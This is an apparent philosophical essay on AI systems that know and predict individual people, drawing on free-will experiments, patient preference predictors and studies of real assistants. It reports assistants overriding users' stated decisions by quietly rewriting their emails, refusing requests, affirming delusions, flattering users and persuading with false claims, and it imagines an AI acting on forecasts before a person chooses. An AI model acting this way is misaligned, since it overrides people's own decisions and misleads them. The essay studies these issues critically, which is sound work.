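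Rosenhagen gives a reason to take such objections seriously even when the AI is probably right. He imagines twins, Pia and Mia, looking at two lines that are equal but appear unequal. Mia has seen the illusion before and judges the lines equal, while Pia has not and judges them different. Pia is mistaken but not unreasonable, given what she knows. If the student disagrees with the AI, the AI should find out what she is basing her view on before it concludes that she is deceiving herself, because sometimes the AI will be the one that lacks the relevant experience.

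### Explaining someone and answering her

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted the feelings that belong to ordinary dealings between people, such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, with what he called the objective attitude. When we take that attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We do this with people who are seriously disturbed, and occasionally with normal people when we want a rest from the strain of involvement. The objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson thought that someone who took a wholly objective attitude to another person could only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

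This describes a caring AI uncomfortably well. Suppose the student finds out about the recordings and says furiously, "You've been working on me since I was nine." The AI predicts that a quiet apology will calm her within five minutes, so it gives one. Even if its prediction is excellent and it wishes her only good, it has treated her anger as a condition to relieve, when she was making an accusation and wanted an answer.

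But explaining someone does not require this. A friend who knows that the student is always short-tempered before an exam may still be hurt by what she says and tell her so. Strawson denied that we should give up resentment and gratitude if everything people do turned out to have a cause. We suspend these attitudes when someone is incapable of ordinary relationships, and the fact that a person's actions have causes does not make them incapable. The explanation replaces a reply only when someone uses it as the reply, as in "you're only saying that because you're tired."

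In Murdoch's example, the mother-in-law comes to see her daughter-in-law justly but never has to hear what the younger woman thinks of this new view. Admirers of the example tend to overlook this weakness. Murdoch supposes that the young couple have emigrated, or that the daughter-in-law is dead, to make sure that the change happens entirely in the mother-in-law's mind. An AI could likewise revise its picture of the student every night, fairly and lovingly, without saying a word to her.

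It is uncertain whether an AI can resent or be grateful, but it can do some of what Strawson had in mind either way. It can answer an accusation by admitting or defending what it did. If the student promises to repay a loan by June, the AI may privately estimate the chance that she will, but it can also rely on her word and complain if she breaks it. Rosenhagen thinks love leaves room for trusting the beloved's view even against one's own reasoning. Strawson's followers may object that an AI that cannot be hurt is only imitating these responses. They may be right, in which case the student will also need people to quarrel with.

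### Knowledge and power

The claim about power holds for every AI that understands the student, and the power grows as the understanding becomes more accurate. A false idea of what frightens her would be of little use for manipulating her. An AI's openness to correction does not reduce this power either, since each correction makes its understanding more useful for manipulation.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a system learns that someone is prone to comparing herself with her peers, it could show her fewer posts in which people boast. An advertiser could use the same knowledge to show her more of them and sell her a watch. Zhao and colleagues name surveillance and persuasion as clear risks of their method, and want users to give explicit consent and control what the system collects. Even with her consent, though, the AI would know her thoroughly while she knew little about it.

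The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the extreme case of understanding a person in the first essay of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He recalls that the film director Werner Herzog looked at footage of wild bears and saw no kinship, understanding or mercy in their faces. Carlsmith writes that superintelligent AIs will at least understand people, though he does not say that they will be merciful. They could know people "better than any guru, friend, parent, therapist", down to their pettiest flaws.

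An AI that knew as little as possible about the student could harm her. If it did not know that she was afraid of her father, it might mention her withdrawal to him. Rosenhagen's argument that nobody can protect a person's autonomy without knowing her seems sound, but someone could use the same knowledge against her. This is a reason to extend the checks that republicans want on an AI's power to what it knows. Knowing the student does not make her any less a separate subject, but it makes it easier for an AI to act as if she were not one.

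### Meeting an unfamiliar mind gently

Carlsmith writes mainly about people who will have to deal with AIs, but much of what he says also applies to AIs dealing with people. He admires a documentary in which the filmmaker Craig Foster dives every day to visit an octopus off the coast of South Africa. She is wary, and he is far stronger. One day he floats outside her den and moves his hand slightly towards her, and she reaches out and touches it. Foster wants to know her, and he lets her decide how close he comes.

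His opposite is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska until one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature but mistook what kind he had found. He also describes a woman who loved a man so much that she took a while to notice he did not love her back. An affectionate AI could make the same mistake and take the student's politeness for closeness, or her silence for consent.

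Carlsmith also distrusts the word "just", as in "it's just statistics". He thinks it reflects boredom more often than a considered view of what something is. An AI that knew the student well could start to think about her this way. It might decide that her passion for varnish is just her grandfather again, and that her doubts are just the usual third-year doubts. Both explanations might be true but incomplete, and an AI that stopped there would have lost interest in what she had found out about varnish.

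None of this requires the AI to share her values, or to see why she holds them. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) imagines people who love paperclips and fill their gardens and garages with them. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that destroys everything to make paperclips.) Most of us would think this a waste of space, but a liberal tolerates it, as he tolerates his neighbours' stamp collections and noise music, provided they respect certain basic norms about harm and consent. Carlsmith does not extend this tolerance to everything people do at home, since nobody may torture a child there.

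In a 2024 lecture on the series, Carlsmith describes how someone could come to lack this tolerance. In a way of thinking he associates with Yudkowsky, neither nature nor intelligence can be trusted to produce anything good by itself. Someone who thinks this way will want to control how things turn out and will see those with different values as a threat. Even small differences look dangerous, because two similar sets of values may lead to very different worlds if someone powerful enough pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith points out that the reasoning would apply between humans too, perhaps even to one's own mother.

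An AI could reason this way about the student while loving her. If it thought that very few ways of living were good and that people nearly always missed them, it would see every departure from its idea of her good as an error to correct, and understanding her differences better would help it correct them. The AI's willingness to let her differ from it protects her, and it could be willing to do so without fully understanding her. Carlsmith's liberal and Glissant agree on this. Rosenhagen's lover goes further than either, because he also helps the one he loves pursue her aims, even if her aim is to make paperclips.

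### What an AI that knows her could do

The student should be able to ask what the AI believes about her and why, and to dispute it. Zhao and colleagues' system makes this feasible because each conclusion comes with the observations behind it and the settings in which it applies. If she disputes a conclusion and the AI is still 92% confident in it, the AI need not pretend to agree. It can tell her once that it sees the matter differently, then discuss her career based on the reasons she gives. On questions of value, such as whether someone cooks too much, the person's own answer should count for more, since the AI has no independent measurement to compare it with.

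The AI should probably wait for the student to ask before showing her its model of her. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants were delighted with their descriptions and wanted to keep copies. One compared the experience to finally seeing themselves in a mirror. But the cook began to doubt a habit he had been content with. A confident description from an AI can change the person it describes, and the student may start to conform to it.

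The AI could also ask the student questions even when it can guess her answers. In the off-switch calculation, asking becomes less valuable as the AI learns more, because questions serve only to get information. People also ask for other reasons. A man who is sure that his friend will want to come to the funeral still asks her, because the invitation matters to her and she may have something to say about it. The student can tell whether the AI's questions are sincere by what it does when she gives an answer it did not expect. Whether its prediction still takes the decision away from her is a separate question. The AI need not ask about everything, just as a friend who has made her tea for ten years need not ask whether she takes milk.

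Finally, the AI could leave some things unexamined if she wishes. Suppose she asks it not to work out why she stopped speaking to her brother. An AI can easily avoid collecting certain facts, and Zhao and colleagues' system already declines to save screens from sensitive websites. But an AI this good at inference might still reach the answer from her calendar and tone of voice. To respect her request, it would have to not pursue the inference, as a tactful friend notices a silence at dinner and doesn't try to explain it. Zhao and colleagues recognise that people may feel uncomfortable when a system perceives so much, and propose that later work should model when to refrain from drawing a conclusion.

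If the AI ignored the tremor in her handwriting because she had asked it not to study her health, it might miss an illness that was treatable in its first year. She may accept that risk or make an exception for anything that threatens her life, and the AI can offer her that choice when she makes the request. If it has already guessed about her brother by then, it should admit that it has a guess, without telling her what it is, and not let the guess affect anything it does for her.

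## Whether being predicted takes a decision away from the person

Suppose the AI becomes almost certain that the student will leave medicine, a month before she makes up her mind. It could keep this forecast to itself, tell her, or act on it before she chooses, for instance by giving her place at the medical school to someone on the waiting list. She might have good reason to object if the AI acted on the forecast, but none if it kept the forecast to itself.

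### A forecast that the AI keeps to itself

Compatibilists hold that a decision can be free even if earlier causes determined it. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* applies this view to prediction. Everything a student does already obeys the laws of physics, yet she still decides what to do. If a superintelligence simulated her deciding, she would still be the reason for her decision.

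The post compares this to a compiler, which turns a human-readable program into instructions a machine can run. Even if someone deletes the original text, its meaning still determines what the machine does. Similarly, the student's neurons carry out her decisions without being their author. An AI that simulated her would also carry them out, perhaps more faithfully. But if the AI overwrote or manipulated her, the result would no longer be her decision, because the person who was meant to make it would be gone.

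Several readers replied that an AI need not overwrite a person, because it could predict how she would respond and choose its words accordingly. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where whoever lights the gas boils the water without directing the individual molecules. Another granted that his decisions would still come from him, but complained that they would reliably serve someone else's goals.

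A sequel, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, tries to define which decisions would still be the student's own. It considers every life she might have led, except those in which something rewrites her brain. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence or skilled swindler. Her decisions across all the remaining lives, taken together, are the standard for what counts as her own decision. This standard doesn't depend on what the AI actually says to her, so the AI cannot shift it.

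It is hard to know which lives to set aside. Under the post's proposal, the student's own decisions within those lives would mostly settle this, which is close to circular. One reader of the earlier post asked whether a person who obeys a cult leader has disappeared too, and why friends' help doesn't have the same effect. Another imagined an AI arranging a minor car accident so that two suitable people meet, and thought this was a fancier version of seating them together at dinner. But these doubts are all about influence, and none of them shows that the student loses anything when an AI foresees her decision and does nothing about it.

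### What people think of perfect prediction

In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson asked 147 students at Georgia State University about a woman called Jill, who wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that as well. They cannot alter her brain activity. On election day they predict how she will vote, and she votes that way.

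Nahmias and Thompson analysed responses from 122 students who passed checks on attention and comprehension. Of these, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and only 12% thought people would lack free will if such a scanner existed. Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could also change her decisions without her noticing. When the neuroscientists did so, 80% said she lacked free will. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports a similar pattern in three experiments, one of which replaced the scanner with mind-readers.

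Nahmias and Thompson explain the difference by whether Jill's reasons affect her vote. They still do when a scanner reads them, but someone who alters her vote bypasses them. Only 21% of the first group thought her reasons had no effect on what she did, and people who thought the scanner made reasons irrelevant were more likely to deny free will.

In the second version, the neuroscientists could alter Jill's votes but left one alone. Only 74% said that she cast this vote freely, compared with 91% when nobody could have altered it. A republican would expect this difference, since the neuroscientists had power over her even when they didn't use it. However, the two figures come from different groups, and some people may have suspected that the neuroscientists did alter the vote. The student's AI is more like these neuroscientists than those in the first version, because it can influence the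 student as well as predict what she will do.

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that participants had accepted the story. They gave both versions to people online and analysed 102 responses. When the neuroscientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said she chose freely, and when they manipulated it, nobody did. But many of those who called her free also contradicted the story. For example, 69% said she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 60% contradicted the story on all three questions designed to check for this.

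People who said Jill could have voted differently may have meant only that she could have done so if she had had different reasons. Rose and colleagues tested this with a simpler story, in which Jill presses a button with her left hand. Participants tended to agree, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale, that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still use the right hand. *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, by Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, reports that people also interpret stories about determinism as if more than one outcome were possible.

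So the experiments leave it unclear whether most people would call a perfectly predictable choice free. They show much more clearly that people distinguish between predicting someone and manipulating her. This distinction may be enough for an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, because the student could do something her AI hadn't predicted. Participants who thought Jill could do the same with the scanner had misread the story.

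### Telling her what she will do

If the AI tells the student its forecast, she can respond to it. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* imagines a superintelligence showing someone a formal proof of what they are about to do. They can refuse, which would make the proof wrong. Only a person who defers to such proofs would act because of one, and the post calls deferring to them "no way to live".

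A reader answered that the AI would take her reaction into account and look for a proof that she would act on after seeing it. Economists had addressed a similar problem in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can allow for people's reactions to it and still be correct, provided those reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

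Suppose the AI tells the student that she will leave medicine with probability q, and hearing this affects how likely she is to leave. The table uses invented numbers to show which forecasts would still be accurate after she heard them.

| How she reacts | Chance that she then leaves | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the forecast | 0.7 | 70% |
| She leans against it | 0.9 − 0.6q | about 56% |
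| She goes along with whatever looks more likely | 0.8 if q is above one half, otherwise 0.2 | 20% and 80% |
| She adopts it as her own chance of leaving | q | Any |

If the student ignores the forecast or tends to go against it, only one number is accurate, and the AI can report it without choosing anything for her. If she goes along with whatever the forecast says is more likely, the AI could tell her either 20% or 80%, and her response would make that number accurate. An AI that aimed only for accuracy would have no reason to prefer either number, but her career might depend on which one it gave.

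If she defers completely to the AI, any forecast it makes will be accurate, so it learns nothing about her by making one. The comments on the first post raise much the same problem of how a superintelligence could know what someone has decided if she is waiting for it to tell her.

Before telling a student how likely she is to leave, the AI should check whether a different forecast would also have come true. If so, it could explain that, or tell her why other students left instead of giving her the number. Their reasons are more useful to her than a probability because she can ask whether they apply to her.

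### Acting before she chooses

Suppose an AI is 99% sure that a student will leave, and it gives away her place in March without her knowledge. In April she withdraws, as it expected. She has the career she wanted, and the next student got an early start. But if she had decided to stay, she would have found that she had no place, because the AI had already settled the question.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* holds that a person can keep her influence over an action even if something else foresees it and carries it out for her, perhaps without her knowledge. On this view, the student's decision might still be hers if an AI simulated her deliberation faithfully enough and filed the form itself. This seems to measure independence too narrowly. The decision may match what she would have chosen, but she has lost the chance to think it through, talk to her grandfather about it and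 change her mind on the last day. If such forecasts are right 99% of the time, one student in a hundred also loses a place she would have kept.

Not everything an AI does in advance is like this. In March it could look up the price of seasoned maple, and nobody would be worse off if she stayed in medicine. The decision is still hers as long as she can choose either way in April and get what she chooses.

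Institutions often act on forecasts about people who have had no chance to prove them wrong. In *If AI Is Predicting Your Future, Are You Still Free?*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that algorithms use past data to infer whether someone will fall ill, change jobs or commit a crime, and that insurance is ceasing to be a way of pooling risk. According to IE University's summary, her thesis is that being able to defy the odds is part of being human and that algorithmic prophecies undermine this ability.

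Prediction can keep someone from a choice that nobody has forbidden, for example by raising the price of their insurance. Suppose that each year 2% of violin makers suffer a hand injury that costs $50,000. If they pool the risk, each pays $1,000 a year. If the insurer can tell who is at higher risk, someone with a 10% chance of injury pays $5,000 and someone with a 0.5% chance pays $250. A student who would have to pay $5,000 a year may never open a workshop. With perfect forecasts, the few who will be injured would pay $50,000 each and everyone else would pay nothing, so there would no longer be any insurance.

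According to Oxford University's *From Ancient Oracles to AI*, Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* that predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves. Suppose a workshop programme turns away 100 applicants because a model gives each a 10% chance of making a living. About ten of them would have succeeded if the model is right, and perhaps forty if it is badly wrong. The programme won't find out whether the model was right, because none of the applicants gets to try.

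Wrong predictions do more harm when everyone uses the same model. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses a good applicant 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five rely on one model, the chance is 30%. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions by an algorithm become a serious moral problem when they shut the same people out of opportunities across a whole field.

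This argument is consistent with the compatibilist one because the two concern different losses. A lender who refuses the student a loan because of what other people did removes one of her options, but does not make her decision for her. Scarce places have to go to someone, though, and a forecast may be fairer than an interviewer's hunch. The programme could give a tenth of its places by lottery, which would give some applicants with poor forecasts a chance to succeed and test whether the forecasts were right. It could also rely on things that applicants can change, such as the quality of their last instrument, rather than where they grew up. Where there is enough for everyone, as with library cards or first lessons, there is little reason to forecast.

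### How accurately models predict individuals

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues published a study of 1,052 Americans, each of whom gave a two-hour interview about their life. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and used it to predict that person's answers to a long social survey. The predictions matched about 69% of people's actual answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. Park and colleagues reported the model's accuracy as 85%, which is 69 divided by 81.

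The interviews improved the predictions, since models given only a person's demographic details scored about 71% by the same measure. The interview-based models were less accurate at predicting how people would behave in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 people and used them to build "digital twins", language models that answer in a particular person's place. The twins matched about 72% of the answers withheld from the models, while people who were asked the same questions again matched about 82% of their own earlier answers. In a larger follow-up that year, Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested such twins in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only about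 0.2.

A model can have high accuracy but a low correlation because people often resemble one another. If 90% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that predicts "yes" for everyone will be right 90% of the time without using any information about individuals. The correlation measures how well the model's predictions track the differences between people. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of that variation, so these twins captured a good deal about people in general but little about how individuals differ.

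Other work has improved predictions of people in general. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than the specialised theories they compared it with. Zhao and colleagues' system for inferring motives comes closer to modelling a particular individual, though the evidence for this is mainly what its participants reported.

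More capable models have come out since Park's and Toubia's studies, so AI may now predict people better than those results show. People answer inconsistently, which limits how well anyone can predict their answers from earlier ones, and few of these studies tested anything like a decision to leave medicine. The AI in the student's story has ten years of conversation to learn from, which none of the studies had. For now, a lender or hospital that claims to know what a particular person will do more likely knows only what people like her usually do.

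### The patient who cannot speak

Doctors sometimes have to act on a guess about what a patient would choose. If she is unconscious and has left no instructions, they often ask her relatives what she would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in various situations and their surrogates, usually relatives, tried to guess their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them.

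(This is close to the 69% in Park's study, but the two figures are not comparable, because the survey questions were about other subjects and often had more than two possible answers.)

Annette Rid and Wendler therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. It would use what similar people say they would want in a patient's situation to estimate what she would want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which they call a "digital psychological twin". They would train a language model on material such as the patient's own writing and her past medical decisions. They argue that this is feasible and desirable but do not test it.

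The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected to the original predictor in 2018 because it relies on "naked statistical evidence". If 80% of the people at a concert climbed over the fence, that would not justify fining any particular member of the audience. Similarly, a patient could object to doctors letting her die just because 80% of women her age would have refused a ventilator, since her own reasons would have played no part in the decision.

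Supporters can reply that the statistics could harm the concert-goer, whereas they make the patient more likely to get the treatment she would have chosen. Relatives also generalise, often from their own preferences. In 2022, E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler reviewed the objections based on autonomy and concluded that none was a reason to reject the predictor. The predictor can't displace an unconscious patient's choice, because she isn't making one.

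The personalised version comes closer to answering Sharadin's objection, because it would draw on what the patient wrote and did. But she didn't write her emails to answer questions about ventilators, and people who fall ill sometimes want things they would have refused when healthy. A model that explained its prediction in her voice might also convince her family more than its accuracy justified.

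Another objection is that patients may care who decides as well as what is decided. Some would rather have a daughter choose, even if she is more likely to get it wrong. This is a good reason to ask people in advance and to give the prediction to relatives as advice. Relatives may welcome the advice, since a 2011 review by Wendler and Rid found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making such decisions, sometimes for years.

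Now suppose the patient wakes up. She understands her situation but can move only her eyes, and it takes her ten minutes to spell out an answer. The predictor is 95% accurate and takes a second. If her doctors used it to spare everyone the effort, they would wrong her even when it predicted her answer correctly. They had to estimate her answer while she was unconscious, but now she can give one, and it decides her treatment, as Bob's refusal of the feeding tube decided his.

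If a patient cannot answer for herself, and a model predicts that she would accept a ventilator but her daughter says she would refuse it, the doctors have to weigh one guess against the other. If the patient herself refuses, they should follow her refusal, because the prediction was either wrong or right only about what she used to want. They may check that she has understood the question, but they should not keep asking until she gives the predicted answer.

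The predictor could still help her communicate by suggesting whole sentences for her to accept or reject, which would save her hours of spelling. But a tired patient may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, so for important decisions her doctors should ask an open question first. If she drifts in and out of confusion and the treatment isn't urgent, they should wait until she is lucid.

The medical student can speak, so the AI has to wait for her form. But she could ask it to advise her doctors if she were ever unconscious, since it might know her wishes better than parents who had always wanted her to be a surgeon. She could still choose her parents, and the AI should not count that as a mistake.

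## What today's assistants do to people's judgement, values and skills

Hundreds of millions of people already ask AI assistants about their partners, illnesses and careers. Researchers have some evidence from real conversations and experiments of how this affects them. None of the assistants they studied knew its users as well as the imaginary AI in the student's story knows her, though some users had given their assistant control over more of their lives than she has.

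### Conversations in which people gave up their own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) To protect users' privacy, they had language models read and classify the conversations. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

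- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgements are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit her values.

In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or, if she is short of time and asks it to draft a public comment, the comment might not express her view.

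A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for these distortions, on a scale from none to severe. The potential is severe if the AI confirms a delusion or makes up facts, if a user says she trusts only its ethical guidance, or if she hands over decisions in many parts of her life. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software.

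The false beliefs usually started with the user. For example, a user suspected that colleagues were spying on her, the AI replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and she built on its answer. Other users asked whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and accepted what it said. People who let the AI direct their actions usually asked for complete scripts. The AI wrote their romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

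These people gave up their decisional independence, whereas the student lost hers when the AI refused to process her form. An anti-paternalist who relies on sovereignty can accept much of this. If someone wants a blunt opinion of her boyfriend, an assistant that only asks what she thinks of him withholds advice she requested. Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone, as a patient does to a doctor, need not be disempowering, so their 8% is not a rate of harm. The delusions are different because a choice based on one is uninformed, and even a soft paternalist would intervene.

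There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they took for conspirators. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that did not fit their values. Typically, they had sent a message the AI drafted and later told it things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own, but few people would notice this happening, and fewer would tell the AI.

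### Why users' approval is a poor test

Users can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief. The share was well below average only when users showed that their actions or value judgements had gone wrong, often by expressing regret.

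Ratings therefore catch a harm only if the user notices it. Any AI that learns what is good for people from their approval has this problem, and asking people again later would only partly solve it. Under the measure in *Constructive Alignment*, which evaluates events by the preferences a person ends up with, the regretted messages would count against the AI. The measure might miss the conspiracy theories, since most of the people who adopted them kept believing them. Extrapolated preferences, meaning what these users would want if they knew more, give the right answer in both cases.

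The ratings are imperfect evidence because people choose whether to rate, they rate whole conversations, and none of them saw what a more careful reply would have looked like. An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), which Sharma and colleagues cite, avoids some of these problems. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted the AI more and rated its answers more highly.

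Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples of them. Increasing the sample size hardly changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement. Training an assistant with such a model would probably not create the problem on its own, but it wouldn't remove it.

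In the rated conversations, potential distortions became more common over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The reason is unclear. The models changed, but people may also have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Transcripts don't show much of what we would like to know. Someone who asks for a breakup message after a month of thought looks the same as someone who has not thought about it. A man who arrives convinced that the police are following him might have become surer of it without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, all from one company's assistant, and their classifiers made mistakes. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of people's ratings on the four-level scale, but a rating that close could still count a mild case as moderate.

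### Emotional dependence

Some users in the same study relied on the AI to get through the day, asking it whether to shower or eat first and worrying about running out of messages. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter came from people who seemed to have nobody else to turn to, or who had rejected the help they had. Most of the others had some human support but found it inadequate. People who had become attached to the AI most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist, though many treated it as a romantic partner.

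People who relied on the AI or were attached to it were also more likely to hold the distorted beliefs and take the regretted actions described above. Dependence may not be the cause, because people in trouble may both rely on an AI and judge badly. A four-week trial with 981 participants, published by Cathy Fang and colleagues in 2025, has the same problem. People who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers assigned each person a kind of conversation, but participants chose how much to talk.

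Experiments that assign people to talk with an AI give a cleaner comparison. Sharma and colleagues cite two such trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a discernible lasting benefit to people's well-being. Luettgau and colleagues also found that people readily followed the AI's personal advice. For a defender of the relational view, it is more worrying that people followed this advice without a discernible lasting benefit than that they became attached. Attachment need not be a problem, since children are attached to good parents.

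### When an assistant acts on its picture of the user

A flattering assistant gives too much weight to what a person says now, but an assistant can also give it too little. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studies assistants that let their picture of a user override her current instruction.

In one test, a model spent ten rounds discussing a dismissed employee with a simulated executive who defended the dismissal, wavered about it, or came to regret it. The executive then changed position and asked for an email or announcement that put the new decision into effect. When models received the same request without the earlier discussion, they always wrote what the executive wanted. After the discussion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Claude usually first asked the executive to explain the change.

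Even when the models wrote the email, they did not always carry out the decision. Of the 197 texts the six models produced, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model wrote that the plan to go public was only paused or delayed. Only 9 emails carried out the decision cleanly.

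Yang then tested what people do with such a letter. In a scripted exercise, 360 people withdrew from an investment they had earlier recommended and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. In one version, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, and 75% of people sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they had meant to cancel. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people sent a letter, but those who did sent one that matched their decision.

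The money was imaginary, everyone had the same scenario, and some of those who sent the suspension letter may have come to prefer it. The exercise still shows why an assistant respects a person's decision better by objecting openly than by quietly changing it, for example by writing a letter that asks for a year's leave when the student wanted to withdraw.

An assistant can also withhold its opinion until someone asks for it. GPT-5.5 raised no objection in any of the 45 runs, but it gave a view based on the earlier discussion every time the executive asked for one. And a user can ask an assistant in advance to refuse her later requests. One programmer in Yang's collection of public reports, who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was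 delighted.

### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI could have changed the student's mind about medicine instead of changing her letter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI changes people's minds, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

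The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which statements to argue for, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Points moved | Extra points moved by AI |
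|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching may have helped them a little, though the improvement could be due to chance.

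The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

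This makes it hard to say whether the AI was manipulating anyone. More claims may make a listener more likely to hear the one argument that matters to her, which would be ordinary persuasion. But she may also be taking the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and the AI would then be exploiting a weakness in her reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

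In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The AI therefore influenced behaviour as well as opinions, though only £1 was at stake.

The effects on opinions had mostly worn off five to ten months later. The AI's had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders detectably affected a new decision about donating. The experiments involved paid strangers exchanging text, so the student's grandfather might still be more persuasive than an AI, especially in his workshop.

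The AIs had been told to persuade, so these results show what an assistant could do, not what it does when someone asks about her career. They weaken Rini's reply that people can argue back against a chatbot as they do with a car salesman, since champion debaters with a coach could not match the AIs. They also give republicans a reason to worry about developers, who can favour one side of an argument by deciding what their model will argue for, even if both sides have the best AI. To leave the student's decision to her, an AI could start by writing less, giving her time to answer, and making only claims it has checked.

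### What people can do after the AI is gone

A person can perform better with an AI yet learn less, because people learn partly through the effort of recalling things and correcting their own mistakes. Tests of learning therefore have to measure performance without the AI.

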